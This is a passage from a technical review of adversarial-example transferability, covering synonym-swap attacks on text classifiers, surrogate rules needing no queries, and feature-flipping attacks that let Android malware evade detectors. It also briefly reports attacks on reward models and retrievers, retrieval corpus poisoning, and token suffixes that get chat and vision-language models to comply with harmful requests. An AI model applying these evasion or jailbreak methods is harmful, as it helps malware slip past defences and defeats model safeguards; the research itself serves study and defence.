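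The resulting ensembles transferred better than single models, and in some cases better than the average base rate. They usually beat ensembles chosen by a senior researcher, especially when the ensembles were small, and adding members beyond six helped little. The researcher's first pair was a word-level LSTM and a character-level CNN. For PWWS on AG News, the algorithm instead picked an LSTM with ELMo and a six-layer word-level CNN. The algorithm's choice fits the pairwise results, in which models with ELMo were the best sources on average (39.2%) and character-level models the worst (26.8%).

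### Replacement rules and a linear surrogate

Yuan and colleagues then used a six-model ensemble to build a fixed list of word replacement rules. For every word in the training texts and every permitted synonym, they made the replacement and added how far the correct label's logit fell to how far the other labels' logits rose. A rule's score is the average of this sum over all the texts containing the word. To attack a new text, an attacker applies the highest-scoring rules for its label until 30% of the words have changed. The attacker needs no access to the target model and doesn't have to query it.

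They also built a simpler list without using any network, scoring each replacement by how strongly the old and new words are associated with each label in the training data. The table compares the success rates of both lists with those of the original attacks, which queried the target between about 100 and 500 times per text.

| Dataset and target | Ensemble rules | Word-count rules | PWWS | Population attack |
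|---|---|---|---|---|
| AG News, average of all 63 | 69.0% | 39.6% | 69.1% | 82.4% |
| AG News, BERT | 33.0% | 19.7% | 33.2% | 65.5% |
| MR, average of all 63 | 87.7% | 79.0% | 92.0% | 95.8% |
| MR, BERT | 58.3% | 45.1% | 78.5% | 92.8% |

On AG News, the ensemble rules did as well as PWWS, though the comparison slightly favours the rules because the 63 targets include the six models in the ensemble. Yuan and colleagues print three examples that fooled all 63 models. In one, "executives" becomes "administrators" and the company Nortel Networks becomes "Nortel Web". The text is still business news, but the company's name is now wrong.

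Yuan and colleagues repeated the whole procedure on a second task, judging whether one sentence follows from another. This test was stricter because they tried the new rules on three models that had played no part in building the rules, including the pretrained transformer XLNet. The rules succeeded 68% to 74% of the time, about the same as TextFooler, which made around 24 queries per text.

The pool contains no linear model, but the word-count rules behave like one. They score each replacement as the old word's weight minus the new word's weight, regardless of the rest of the text, and a swap's gain in a linear model that counts words has the same form. The attack therefore uses a linear surrogate, and its examples fooled networks on 79.0% of MR texts and 39.6% of AG News texts. Without a comparison with random synonym swaps, it is unclear how much of this success comes from the weights.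 The ensemble rules did better, particularly on AG News, which suggests that the networks also share weaknesses that word counts do not capture. The experiment did not test the networks' examples on the linear surrogate, so it covers only one direction of transfer.

### Brittle patterns in shared training data

Yuan and colleagues attribute the rules' success to biases in the training data. In MR, for example, "flaws" is associated with positive reviews and "flaw" with negative ones, so replacing "flaws" with "flaw" pushes a positive review towards the wrong label. Models trained on the same reviews can all learn this pattern. Some of these patterns are probably accidents, because MR has only about 9,000 short training texts and several words in the published rules have no recorded association with one of the two labels.

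The general form of this idea comes from research on images. In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019) define a feature as any function f that turns an input x into a number. With labels y of +1 and −1, a feature is useful if the average of y·f(x) is positive. A useful feature is non-robust if an attacker can turn that average negative by making the worst permitted change to each input.

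The definition also works for word swaps, since it does not require the changes to be small. Suppose every review contains either "splendid" or "excellent", and f is +1 for "splendid" and −1 for "excellent". If 60% of positive reviews and 40% of negative reviews say "splendid", the average of y·f(x) is 0.2. A model can gain accuracy by using this feature, but an attacker who may swap the two words can always choose the misleading one, which makes the average −1.

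To show that such features exist in images, Ilyas and colleagues altered each training image very slightly so that a standard network assigned it to a different class, then labelled it with that class. The whole training set looked mislabelled to a person. A new network trained on it still classified 43.7% of unaltered test images correctly on CIFAR-10 (small photographs in ten classes), compared with 95.3% after normal training. The alterations must therefore have contained patterns that also predict the class in ordinary images.

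Ilyas and colleagues linked this to transfer by training five architectures on the mislabelled images. The better an architecture then did on ordinary test images, the more often adversarial examples from the original network fooled a normally trained network of that architecture. This supports the idea that transfer depends on learning the same brittle features, although five architectures is a small sample. They accept that adversarial examples can have other causes, and cite another researcher's perturbations, which were designed not to transfer and could not be used to train a good classifier.

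*Adversarial Perturbations Are Not So Weird* (2021) divides non-robust features into artefacts of a dataset and patterns tied to features people would recognise. Both kinds seem to occur in the replacement rules for MR. "Web" and "network" should have little to do with whether a film is good, so their opposite associations look like an artefact. Replacing "brilliant" with "brainy" loses some of the praise, so a model whose output changes is using a real difference in meaning.

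### What shared data leaves unexplained

All 63 models learned from the same two training sets, so shared data alone can't explain why tokenisation made so much difference. Tokenisation must also affect which patterns a model learns. A word-level model treats "flaw" and "flaws" as unrelated symbols and can easily learn opposite weights for them. A character-level model receives two nearly identical strings, so it is more likely to treat them alike.

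The "Storage" example points to a second mechanism. Five rare replacements, including "entrepot", "storehouse" and "repositing", had identical effects in each of the twelve word-level models. These words were probably missing from the models' vocabulary, so the models received the same "unknown" marker for each. If so, a rare synonym effectively deletes the original word, just as a misspelling does. It can fool two word-level models because both lose a word they depend on, while a character-level model still receives the letters of the replacement.

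*Understanding Adversarial Transfer* (Gupta, Schaeffer and colleagues, 2025) considers a network f(x) = w·φ(x), where φ turns the input into an internal vector and w contains one weight per entry. A second network rotates the internal vector and adjusts the weights to compensate, so both networks give the same output for every input. Any change to the input therefore transfers perfectly, but a change computed for the first network's internal vector usually doesn't transfer to the second's. If the rotation is random and the vector has H entries, the effect on the second network is zero on average, and its typical size is about √(2/(πH)) of the effect on the first. For a standard BERT vector, which has 768 entries, that is about 3%.

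Gupta and colleagues found the same contrast in ten image classifiers that differed only in their random initialization. Changes to the pixels transferred well, but changes to the internal layers mostly did not.

A synonym swap can transfer between models because it changes the text they all receive. But the proof guarantees perfect transfer only if both models respond identically to every text, and models with different vocabularies will often respond differently to rare words. A swap that works because the replacement was absent from one model's training data is more like a change to that model's internal vector.

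This makes the shared-features explanation more plausible but also harder to test, because one can explain any failure of transfer by saying that the models learned different features. Repeating the mislabelling experiment with text would test it independently. If the explanation is right, a character-level model should learn little from texts altered to fool a word-level model. Gradient alignment can't test this, because the two models have different input features, so their gradients have no shared components to compare.

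### Later attacks on pretrained models

Much of the newer work attacks models that score texts instead of classifying them. *Unifying Adversarial Robustness and Training Across Text Scoring Models* (Tamber, Oyarhoseini and Lin, 2026) tests three kinds. A dense retriever turns search queries and passages into vectors and ranks the passages by similarity to the query. A reranker reads the query and each passage together. A reward model rates a language model's answers during training. An attack succeeded if it made an irrelevant passage rank first or a worse answer outscore a better one.

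The table shows the success rates, with the average number of editing steps in brackets. Attacks that failed count as 512 steps, the maximum.

| Model | Typos and word shuffling | Gradient-guided swaps | Swaps proposed by a language model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retriever (BERT-based) | 99.7% (63) | 100% (16) | 100% (34) |
| Reranker (Qwen3, 0.6 billion parameters) | 94.2% (122) | 97.9% (62) | 93.8% (88) |
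| Reward model (Llama 3.2, 3 billion parameters) | 93.3% (98) | 95.3% (94) | 99.3% (49) |

These attacks made far more edits than a typical synonym attack and didn't have to preserve the text's meaning, so their success rates are not comparable with those for the 63 classifiers. The results do show that newer pretrained models are still easy to fool when the attacker can search long enough. Tamber and colleagues found that smaller limits made the models look more robust than they were. Training the reward model against several attacks together reduced the success rate of gradient-guided swaps to 64.7%, but swaps proposed by a language model still succeeded 97.0% of the time. In this paper, "robustness transfer" means that a defence against one attack also works against another. The experiments did not test one model's adversarial texts on another model.

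Evidence on that kind of transfer is patchier. *A Grey-box Text Attack Framework using Explainable AI* (2025) reports three altered sentences that fooled BERT and ELECTRA, a related model, but not DistilBERT. These are weak evidence of how often attacks usually transfer, because the experiment kept only sentences that fooled at least two of its four models. *Toward Understanding the Transferability of Adversarial Suffixes in Large Language Models* (Ball, Hasrati and colleagues, 2025) describes it as well established that token strings optimised on one chat model often work on others.

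Research on retrievers tests transfer more directly, by computing adversarial documents on one retriever and adding them to the collection that another searches. *On the Robustness of LLM-Based Dense Retrievers* (2026) does this for every pair of models it studies, and cautions that attacks computed on a weak surrogate can make a large retriever look much safer than it is. *Unsupervised Corpus Poisoning Attacks in Continuous Space for Dense Retrieval* (2025) also describes its documents as transferable. Its method alters internal vectors but produces text that any retriever can process.

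One of these studies includes targets that resemble linear models. Sparse retrievers rank passages by the terms they share with the query, and the simplest add up a weight for each shared term. *Tricking Retrievers with Influential Tokens* (2025) used a neural retriever, GTR-base, to compute 50 passages and found that they transferred very well to sparse retrievers. But both this attack and an earlier one did much worse on datasets other than the one used to create the passages. The passages usually contained important words from the queries, which raise a passage's score in any retriever that rewards matching words. Because both kinds of retriever reward this obvious feature, transfer from a network to a nearly linear model doesn't require a hidden quirk of the training data here.

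## One shift that fools both a linear model and a deep network

The word-count rules work like a linear model, yet they fooled neural networks on MR and AG News. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) had already proposed a general reason for such transfer in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*. They argued that tiny changes to many features can add up to a large change in a linear model's score, and that deep networks are linear enough to have the same weakness.

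### Many tiny changes or a few whole steps

Suppose an attacker can shift each of a linear model's n features by up to ε. The worst shift moves every feature by ε in whichever direction hurts the score. This changes the score by εmn, where m is the average absolute weight. For an image with 784 pixels and an average absolute weight of 0.1, shifting each pixel by 0.05 changes the score by about 3.9.

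Deep networks are nonlinear, but Goodfellow and colleagues point out that designers build them from parts that behave linearly over wide ranges to make them easier to train. They tested the idea with the fast gradient sign method, which computes one gradient and shifts every feature by ε in the direction that increases the loss. The test images were handwritten digits from MNIST, with pixel values from 0 to 1. With ε = 0.25, a softmax classifier (logistic regression for more than two classes) misclassified 99.9% of the images, and a maxout network, a type of deep network, misclassified 89.4%. Like HotFlip's gradient estimate, this attack suits linear models better, so the gap does not show that the deep network was harder to fool.

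When each feature can only flip between 0 and 1, the most that K flips can change a linear score depends on the K largest weights, not on the number of features. Shifting 1,000 features by 0.01 each and flipping ten of them both add up to 10 units of change. The small shifts change a linear score by 10m, where m is the mean absolute weight, and the ten flips change it by at least as much if the attacker can flip the features with the largest weights. But the flips move the input ten times as far in a straight line (√10, or about 3.2, compared with 0.32), so a gradient computed at the starting point is a less reliable guide to how a network's output will change.

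Tanay and Griffin (2016), in *A Boundary Tilting Perspective on the Phenomenon of Adversarial Examples*, object that the score also grows with the number of features, so the perturbation's effect relative to the score stays the same. They enlarged MNIST images from 28 × 28 to 200 × 200 pixels and trained a linear SVM on each version to tell 3s from 7s. Both models had an error rate of 2.7%, and the perturbations needed to fool them were equally visible. Their objection is even stronger for flips, because if extra features add evidence for the correct label, the margin grows, but the gain from K flips grows only if the largest weights do too.

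Goodfellow and colleagues also concluded that linear models cannot learn to resist adversarial examples, because their output cannot stay constant around each training example and still differ between examples. A network with a hidden layer can, at least in principle, and training the maxout network on adversarial examples reduced its error rate on them from 89.4% to 17.9%. But a linear model does not always need such protection. Tanay and Griffin trained a linear SVM on images whose left half was random noise and whose right half was all black or all white. The SVM gave nearly equal weight to every pixel in the right half. Changing its decision required switching that whole half between black and white, which also changes the true label.

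### Whether networks resemble linear models

Goodfellow and colleagues suggest that adversarial examples transfer because neural networks all resemble the linear classifier learned from the same training data. If so, a linear model should give a network's adversarial examples the same wrong labels as the network does. On examples that fooled the maxout network, the linear softmax classifier gave the same wrong label 54.6% of the time. An RBF network, which responds strongly only to inputs near certain points, did so 16.0% of the time. Much of this gap arose because the RBF network misclassified fewer of the examples. On the examples each model did misclassify, the softmax classifier matched the maxout network's label 84.6% of the time and the RBF network 54.3%.

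Even 54.3% is far more than chance when there are nine possible wrong digits, so the linear model's resemblance to the network is a matter of degree. The test would also be uninformative for a malware detector with two labels, because any two models that are both wrong must agree.

Sotoudeh and Thakur (2019), in *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks*, tested whether networks are nearly linear between an image and its adversarial version. They used networks with ReLU units, which turn negative inputs into zero and leave positive ones unchanged. Such a network is exactly linear within each of many small regions, but its slope differs from region to region. The line from an image to its adversarial version crossed many regions, and the gradients along it differed from the starting gradient by more than 250% on average. Networks trained to resist adversarial examples were more linear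 than ordinary ones, with up to five times fewer regions along such lines.

This is hard to reconcile with the claim that networks are fragile because they are too linear. An almost linear function can still be robust if its slope is small compared with the margin. But a perturbation can transfer from a linear model even to a network that is far from linear, because the network's score only has to fall overall, however unevenly, along the direction in which the linear model is weak.

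Training may tend to produce such a shared direction. Li, Pan and colleagues (2024) prove this in *Feature Averaging* for data in which each class consists of several clusters with perpendicular centres. When a ReLU network with one hidden layer learns the class labels by gradient descent, each hidden unit's weights approach an average of cluster centres instead of a single centre. A shift against this average fools the network. With k clusters, the shift can be roughly √k times shorter than the most robust network would withstand, or about ten times shorter with 100 clusters. The same network can reach the best possible robustness if it learns to identify each input's cluster instead of only its class.

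### Shifting inputs along the difference between class means

Tramèr, Papernot and colleagues (2017), in *The Space of Transferable Adversarial Examples*, tried a shift of this kind on several trained models. Let d be half the difference between the average input in class +1 and the average input in class −1, and let ‖d‖ be its length. For an input with label y, the perturbation is

r = −εy·d/‖d‖.

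It moves the input a distance ε in the direction of the other class, and it is the same whichever model is under attack.

For a linear model f(x) = w·x + b, the margin y·f(x) is positive when the model is right. If both classes count equally, the average margin is w·d, because b cancels out. Shifting every input by −y·d lowers every margin by exactly w·d, so the average margin falls to zero. Any linear model that classifies every input correctly has a positive w·d, so the shift lowers its margins too. People may barely notice the shift if the class means are close together compared with the variation within each class.

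A network also has the form f(x) = w·φ(x) + b, where φ stands for all the layers before the last. Let D be half the difference between the class averages of φ(x). By the same calculation, moving every φ(x) by −y·D would reduce the average margin to zero. The attacker can only change the input, however, so the result depends on what r does to φ(x). Tramèr and colleagues split this change into two parts:

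φ(x + r) − φ(x) = αD + βE,

where E is perpendicular to D and has the same length. The shift carries over from the input to the learned features if it moves them far enough along D towards the other class and not too far sideways. They call φ pseudo-linear in r when this is so. With c as the cosine of the angle between w and D, they state that r will fool the model on at least some inputs if c is well above the model's error rate and

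average of −yα ≥ 1 + ((1 − c)/c) × average of |β|.

The 1 is the movement that brings the average margin to zero. The last term allows for sideways movement that happens to push the score back up. If c is 0.68 and |β| averages 0.5, −yα must average at least 1.24.

This allowance appears to be too small. The proof uses 1 − c as the largest possible cosine between w and E, but the correct maximum is √(1 − c²). With that correction, the value required in the example rises from 1.24 to 1.54. Tramèr and colleagues expect their bound to be loose in practice, since w is unlikely to line up with the sideways movement, but the condition as printed does not guarantee the result.

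The accuracy figures do not depend on the proof. The table shows how the shift with ε = 4 affects four models that classify MNIST digits as 3s or 7s. The quadratic model uses products of pairs of pixels. Some shifted images contain a faint trace of another digit but remain easy to read.

| Model | Accuracy before shift | Accuracy after shift | Cosine c | Meets the printed condition |
|---|---|---|---|---|
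| Linear | 98.2% | 39% | 0.55 | Yes |
| Quadratic | 99.3% | 51% | 0.51 | Yes |
| Fully connected network | 99.3% | 43% | 0.68 | Yes |
| CNN | 99.9% | 76% | 0.79 | No |

The fully connected network did almost as badly as the linear model. The CNN was the most robust even though its last layer was the most closely aligned with the difference in class means, so alignment in the last layer is not enough to make a network vulnerable. It also matters whether the earlier layers preserve the direction of the shift.

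### The same shift on Android apps

The discrete version used a balanced subset of DREBIN. Tramèr and colleagues used feature selection to reduce about 500,000 features to 1,000, and all their models were more than 94% accurate. They applied the class-mean shift and then rounded every feature back to 0 or 1. This changed fewer than 10 features on average. Accuracy fell to 65% for the linear model and 72% for the network.

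Rounding turns the shift into a fixed list of flips, because a feature changes only if the shift moves it by more than 0.5. Suppose ‖d‖ is 1.5 and ε is 3. If 70% of malicious apps and 10% of benign apps request a permission, its entry in d is 0.3, so the shift moves it by 0.6 and it flips. If the shares are 30% and 20%, the entry is 0.05 and the shift moves the permission by only 0.1, so rounding restores its original value. The attack therefore changes a malicious app by removing features that are much more common in malware and adding features that are much more common in benign apps. It does the reverse to a benign app.

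The attack is much like Lowd and Meek's lists of good words, which also worked on two models but were made without using either. Their lists ranked words by frequency ratio, but the class-mean shift uses the difference in frequency. To a linear model, a feature found in 2% of malware and in no benign apps is strong evidence of malware, but its entry in d is only 0.01, so the shift doesn't flip it. The attack may therefore miss the best flips against the linear model.

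The seven-point gap is weak evidence that the linear model was more vulnerable. Tramèr and colleagues chose a perturbation that works on linear models by design, and they did not search for the flips that would damage either model most. They also give one accuracy figure for both classes, so it is unclear how much of the drop came from malware passing as benign, which is the only error a real attacker wants. They did not check whether the altered apps would still run, which is doubtful when the attack removes features.

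### Many separate sets of flips

A second DREBIN experiment measured how many separate ways there are to fool two neural networks. It used a variant of the Jacobian-based saliency map attack, which scores each feature by how far changing it should move the output towards the wrong label. The usual attack changes one or two features, recomputes the scores and repeats. Tramèr and colleagues instead computed the scores once and divided the best features among k sets with no features in common. They assigned features in descending order of score, each to the set with the lowest total score that still had room. For example, six features with scores of 9, 8, 7, 6, 5 and 4 fill three sets of two, each totalling 13.

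For 89% of inputs, at least one set of ten or fewer feature flips fooled the source network. On average, 42 separate sets did so, and 22 of these also fooled the target network. Flipping ten random features caused no more errors than leaving the apps unaltered. Tramèr and colleagues counted transfer only where both networks had classified the original app correctly.

If each of the 42 sets had the full 10 features, together they would contain 420 of the 1,000 features. A network that relied on a handful of features could not be vulnerable to so many separate attacks. In a linear model with the same property, the flips in all 42 sets would together have to shift the score by at least 42 times the margin. If a defender prevented changes to any one set, an attacker would still have dozens of others. Tramèr and colleagues did not check that every altered app kept its malicious or benign behaviour,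 so some of the sets may be useless in practice.

The 89% came from choosing flips with the help of the network's own gradients. This fooled the network far more often than the class-mean shift, which left a similar network with 72% accuracy after a similar number of flips. There is no matching figure for the linear model, so the two experiments together still do not show which model is more vulnerable.

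On MNIST, Tramèr and colleagues could count perpendicular directions instead of separate sets of flips. For two fully connected networks, they found an average of 44 such directions per image, and 25 of them transferred. For two CNNs, they found 15, and only 2 transferred. The chance of transfer therefore varies a lot even between networks of the same general type.

### How far apart the decision boundaries are

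Tramèr and colleagues also measured how far an input has to move in a given direction before a model's label changes, and how much this distance differs between two models. They compared logistic regression, an SVM and a neural network in three directions: towards an adversarial example, towards a real input from another class, and towards a random point. For most pairs of models and most directions, the two models' decision boundaries were closer to each other than either was to the input.

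In the adversarial direction on MNIST, the source network's boundary was 1.64 away on average, and a second network's boundary differed from it by 0.32. Training the second network to resist adversarial examples increased the difference to 0.63. Going past the source's boundary therefore helps a perturbation transfer. A length of 2.27, the sum of 1.64 and 0.63, would still typically cross both boundaries, and the attacks used a length of 5. An attack that searched for small perturbations within a single linear region of the source network transferred only 17% of the time, compared with 95% for a full gradient step.

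Attacks on the SVM were an exception, as the models' decision boundaries were much further apart in the adversarial direction. Tramèr and colleagues suspect this is because their SVM handles the ten classes by training a separate classifier for each digit.

The boundary measurements on DREBIN showed the same general pattern, but they used unrounded features because whole steps would have made the distances too coarse. The distances therefore pass through points that no real app can occupy, such as one with 0.4 of a permission. They show that the models' functions are similar in the space between real apps, but they don't show how many features an attacker needs to flip.

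Two linear models can have boundaries at the same straight-line distance from an input and still differ greatly in how easy they are to fool with discrete changes. Suppose a model has 1,000 features and its boundary is 2 units away. If only four weights are nonzero, and they are equal, reaching the boundary takes four flips. If all 1,000 weights are equal, it takes about 63, because each flip covers much less of the distance to the boundary.

 

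*Who's Afraid of Adversarial Transferability?* (2021) argues that whether an example transfers depends only on the structure of the two models' decision boundaries, and that average transfer rates are of limited use to an attacker with a single attempt. Even an 80% chance of success would be too low for someone trying to get past an airport's facial recognition system.

### Two fragile models with different weak points

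Tramèr and colleagues built a case in which two accurate models are both easy to fool, but adversarial examples computed on one don't fool the other. They began with a linear and a quadratic model that told 3s from 7s with over 98% accuracy. At that stage, adversarial examples still transferred between the two models more than 60% of the time.

They then changed two pixels in the centre of every image, giving them opposite signs in images of 3s and the same sign in images of 7s. The product of the two pixels therefore identifies the class perfectly, although neither pixel alone gives any information about it. A linear model can't use this relationship, but a quadratic model can give the product a large weight.

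Here is a made-up version with small numbers. Let s be the evidence from the rest of the image, with positive values favouring a 3, and let p and q be the two centre pixels. The linear model's score is s, and the quadratic model's score is 0.2s − pq. The image is a 3, with s = 1, p = 1 and q = −1. A model classifies it correctly if its score is positive.

| Change to the image | Linear score | Quadratic score |
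|---|---|---|
| None | 1.0 | 1.2 |
| Ordinary pixels, lowering s to −0.5 | −0.5 | 0.9 |
| Sign of q | 1.0 | −0.8 |
| Both | −0.5 | −1.1 |

Each model has a small perturbation that fools it, and neither perturbation fools the other model. Tramèr and colleagues found the same in their experiment, where fooling both models required combining the two perturbations. (They describe the attack on the quadratic model as flipping the sign of the two centre pixels, but flipping both would leave the product unchanged, so the attack presumably flips one.)

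The class-mean shift fails on the quadratic model for a related reason. The two centre pixels each have the same average in both classes, so the shift does not change them. But their product separates the classes better than any other feature of the quadratic model, so D points mostly along that product. The shift hardly moves φ(x) in this direction, and α stays close to zero.

The same thing could happen with yes-or-no features. Suppose malware always has exactly one of two permissions, while benign apps have both or neither. Flipping either permission would then fool a model that relies on the pair, but would not change the output of a linear model that gives both permissions zero weight.

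The counterexample shows that adversarial perturbations can fail to transfer between two models even when both are accurate, both are fragile, and both learned from the same images with access to the same pixels. Tramèr and colleagues designed the dataset to produce this failure and leave open whether any real dataset behaves this way, so the example does not show that such failures are common. In principle, a detector could be safe from transferred attacks but still vulnerable to white-box ones. It would lose this protection if an attacker could query it enough to train a close copy.

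### Later work on when transfer fails

Charles, Rosenberg and Papailiopoulos (2018), in *A Geometric Perspective on the Transferability of Adversarial Directions*, show that transfer can work one way only, from networks to linear models. They prove that all linear models that classify a training set perfectly share a weak direction, given by the weights of the max-margin SVM. They also prove that the direction from any training example labelled −1 to any labelled +1 is a weak direction shared by some ReLU networks with one hidden layer. The region these networks label −1 has no dents or holes, so an input that keeps moving in this direction must eventually leave it. The same holds for linear models, so the networks' direction works on them too. The SVM's direction may not work on the networks, because an input moving that way may never leave the region.

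These theorems set no limit on how far an input can move, so they have little bearing on attacks limited to a few flips. Charles and colleagues also tested transfer on MNIST, with 50 linear SVMs and 50 networks, each trained on 10,000 random images. Adversarial examples computed on the networks fooled the SVMs much more often than random noise did, but those computed on the SVMs fooled the networks only slightly more often than noise did.

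This seems to conflict with the result for the class-mean shift, which fooled a network nearly as often as a linear model. One possible reason is that a linear model's weights don't always point along the difference in class means. Tanay and Griffin found that the weights of a heavily regularised SVM point close to that direction, while those of a weakly regularised one tilt away from it to fit the training data more closely. Attacks on a tilted SVM would exploit details that a network may not have learned. Charles and colleagues did not vary the regularisation, so their experiment cannot confirm this explanation.

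More recent theory bounds transfer using gradient alignment, the cosine of the angle between two models' input gradients. *DRIFT* (2025) describes a defence that places different filters in front of a classifier and trains them to make their gradients less aligned. Its main theorem bounds the probability that an attack computed through one filter succeeds through the others. The bound is proportional to the average alignment, the size of the perturbation and the size of the gradients. *Tuning for Two Adversaries* (2025) builds on an earlier bound that also depends on how quickly each model's gradient changes.

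Both results depend on perturbations being small. The bound in *Tuning for Two Adversaries* holds only while a sum of terms in ε and ε² stays below a fixed loss value, and flipping ten binary features already gives ε² = 10. Low gradient alignment may still make transfer between malware detectors less likely, but these theorems do not guarantee that for discrete changes.

Discrete attacks can transfer unevenly between current kinds of model. Gupta and colleagues optimised strings of text tokens on pairs of vision-language models, which accept both images and text, so that adding a string to a harmful request would make the models comply. They then tried each string on 14 other models. The same string could succeed every time on one model and never on another, and there were signs that it worked better on models built from the same language model as the source. When they instead optimised numerical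 vectors and fed these directly into ordinary language models in place of tokens, the attacks almost never transferred.

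## Which malware classifiers make good sources and weak targets

The theorems that link transfer to gradient alignment cover only small perturbations, so they do not establish whether alignment also predicts transfer when an attacker adds whole features to an app. Demontis and colleagues tested this in *Why Do Adversarial Attacks Transfer?* (2018). They worked out which properties of two models should make a perturbation transfer, then attacked six kinds of Android malware detector, three of them linear. They trained each kind with weak and strong regularisation, which most other comparisons of linear models and networks did not do.

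### Three quantities that affect transfer

Let g and s be the input gradients of the target and the source at some input. A small perturbation δ raises the target's loss by about δ·g, the sum of each feature's change times its entry in g. For a linear target f, this is exact for changes of any size, because these attacks use the loss −y·f(x).

The attacker knows only s. If δ may have length at most ε, the source's loss rises most when δ points along s, so the attacker picks δ = εs/‖s‖. Inserting this into δ·g gives the effect on the target:

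increase in the target's loss = ε(s·g)/‖s‖ = ε‖g‖ cos θ,

where θ is the angle between s and g. An attacker who knew the target would move along g instead and gain ε‖g‖.

The size of the target's input gradient, ‖g‖, limits the damage any attack can do. The gradient alignment, cos θ, is the fraction of the white-box damage that a transferred attack achieves. The length of the source's gradient, s, cancels out, so being easy to fool does not in itself make a model a better source. A target that is vulnerable to white-box attacks can still be hard to attack by transfer. If ‖g‖ is 4 and the alignment is 0.1, the loss rises by 0.4ε, compared with 0.6ε for a target with ‖g‖ = 1 and an alignment of 0.6.

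The third quantity does not come from this formula. Real loss functions are curved, and the attacker's search stops at whatever local peak it finds on the source. If training the source on a different sample of apps would have moved that peak, the target probably doesn't have it. Demontis and colleagues therefore train the source on several samples from the same population and compute the variance of its loss ℓ at a given input:

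V = E[ℓ²] − (E[ℓ])².

For example, if three training samples give losses of 1.0, 1.1 and 1.2, V is about 0.007. If they give 0.2, 1.1 and 2.0, V is 0.54, and attacks from the second source should transfer worse. V is only an indirect measure, because it uses the loss at the unaltered input and the attack ends at an altered one. It also overlaps with alignment, since a source that changes with every training sample usually has gradients that change too.

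### When the attacker can add only a few features

For yes-or-no features, the natural limit is the number of additions, K. The best attack on the source adds the K absent features with the largest positive entries in s. If A is this set of features, the target's loss rises by about

the sum of gᵢ over all features i in A.

A white-box attacker would instead get the sum of the K largest entries of g among the absent features. A transferred attack is therefore as good as a white-box attack if the same K absent features rank highest in both models, even if the other features rank differently. The cosine depends on every feature, including those the app already has and those no attacker would add.

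Here is a made-up case with five absent features, where each number is the gain from adding that feature.

| Feature | Target | Source P | Source Q |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.4 |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| 3 | 0.4 | −0.3 | 0.5 |
| 4 | 0.1 | −0.3 | 0.5 |
| 5 | −0.1 | 0.3 | 0.0 |
| Cosine with the target | | 0.44 | 0.86 |

With two additions allowed, an attacker using source P adds features 1 and 2 and gains 1.1 on the target, the most that any two additions can gain. An attacker using source Q adds features 3 and 4 and gains only 0.5, although Q's alignment with the target is almost twice as high as P's. With four additions allowed, the attacker using Q adds features 1 to 4 and gains 1.6, while the attacker using P finds only three features worth adding (1, 2 and 5) and gains 1.0. Overall alignment therefore matters more, relative to agreement on the top few features, as the number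 of allowed additions grows.

Demontis and colleagues note that the definition of alignment changes slightly for perturbations not limited by length, but their malware figures are still cosines. For a network, even the sum over A is only an estimate, because g changes after each addition.

### White-box attacks on ten detectors

DREBIN contains around 120,000 legitimate and 5,000 malicious apps. Demontis and colleagues kept only the 5,000 of its million or so features whose frequencies differ most between the two classes, which lowered detection by about 2% on average. The class-mean shift follows these same frequency differences. The source and target models trained on separate sets of apps, apparently 30,000 each. The attacks altered 1,000 other malware samples, adding up to 30 features to each and removing none. At its chosen threshold, each detector flagged 0.5% of legitimate apps.

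The linear detectors were an SVM, logistic regression and ridge, which fits a linear function to the labels +1 and −1 by least squares. The nonlinear ones were an SVM with an RBF kernel and a network with two hidden layers. The table shows the percentage of malware each detector missed when the attacker had full knowledge of that detector.

| Detector | Regularisation | No attack | 5 additions | 10 additions | 30 additions |
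|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear SVM | Weak | 13 | 98 | 100 | 100 |
| Linear SVM | Strong | 12 | 27 | 56 | 95 |
| Logistic regression | Weak | 7 | 84 | 97 | 100 |
| Logistic regression | Strong | 7 | 57 | 90 | 100 |
| Ridge | Weak | 8 | 99 | 100 | 100 |
| Ridge | Strong | 8 | 34 | 92 | 100 |
| RBF SVM | Weak | 5 | 49 | 73 | 91 |
| RBF SVM | Strong | 8 | 17 | 34 | 75 |
| Neural network | Weak | 5 | 57 | 83 | 100 |
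| Neural network | Strong | 11 | 35 | 65 | 97 |

Within each algorithm, stronger regularisation made the detector harder to fool. With five additions, this held for all five algorithms in all ten repetitions, judging by the reported significance levels. For example, five additions got 98% of malware past the weakly regularised linear SVM but only 27% past the strongly regularised one.

One reason is that a penalty on squared weights favours spreading weight over several features. Suppose two features always occur together in legitimate apps. A weight of 1 on one of them adds 1 to the penalty, while a weight of 0.5 on each adds 0.5 in total. The two versions score those apps identically, but in the second an attacker has to add both features to get the effect that adding one had in the first. Detectors trained to have even weights spread the weight more widely still.

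### Whether the nonlinear detectors were safer

Demontis and colleagues also conclude that nonlinear detectors are generally more robust than linear ones. The evidence for this is weaker than for the claim about regularisation. With five additions, the six linear detectors missed about two thirds of the malware on average, and the four nonlinear ones about 40%. But the strongly regularised linear SVM was harder to fool than either network at all three budgets. It also missed more malware than either network before the attack, so comparing total misses understates its robustness. Five additions raised its missed share by 15 percentage points, compared with 24 for the strongly regularised network.

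A second experiment, which used handwritten 8s and 9s, gave a similar result. The attack could change every pixel as long as the whole change had length at most 1. The strongly regularised linear SVM and the strongly regularised network each misclassified about 20% of the digits, while the weakly regularised linear SVM misclassified 96%. In both experiments, the strongly regularised RBF SVM did best of the nonlinear models.

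The averages are also hard to interpret because "weak" and "strong" mean different things for different algorithms. On digits, the setting that controls regularisation differed by a factor of 10,000 between the two SVMs without an RBF kernel, but only by a factor of 10 between the two logistic models. A more strongly regularised logistic regression might have done as well as the SVM.

The search may also have got stuck on the nonlinear models, as it did on the PDF network, and made them look safer than they are. Demontis and colleagues reduced this risk by starting each search on a nonlinear model from two different points. If a search had still got badly stuck, a perturbation computed on another model might have worked better than the white-box one. No transferred attack on a malware detector did better than the white-box attack on that detector. This suggests that the searches didn't get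 badly stuck, but all the attacks could have missed the same weakness.

Demontis and colleagues warn against comparing the sizes of input gradients across algorithms to judge which detector is easier to fool. On the digits, weakly regularised logistic regression had the largest gradients but was not the easiest model to fool. Multiplying a linear model's weights and constant by ten makes its gradient ten times as large but changes none of its decisions, because the margins also grow tenfold. Different algorithms produce scores on different scales, so a larger gradient doesn't necessarily mean that the attacker needs fewer changes. Within one algorithm the scales are more similar, and the detector with larger gradients was consistently easier to fool. Loss variance is also unreliable for comparing different algorithms.

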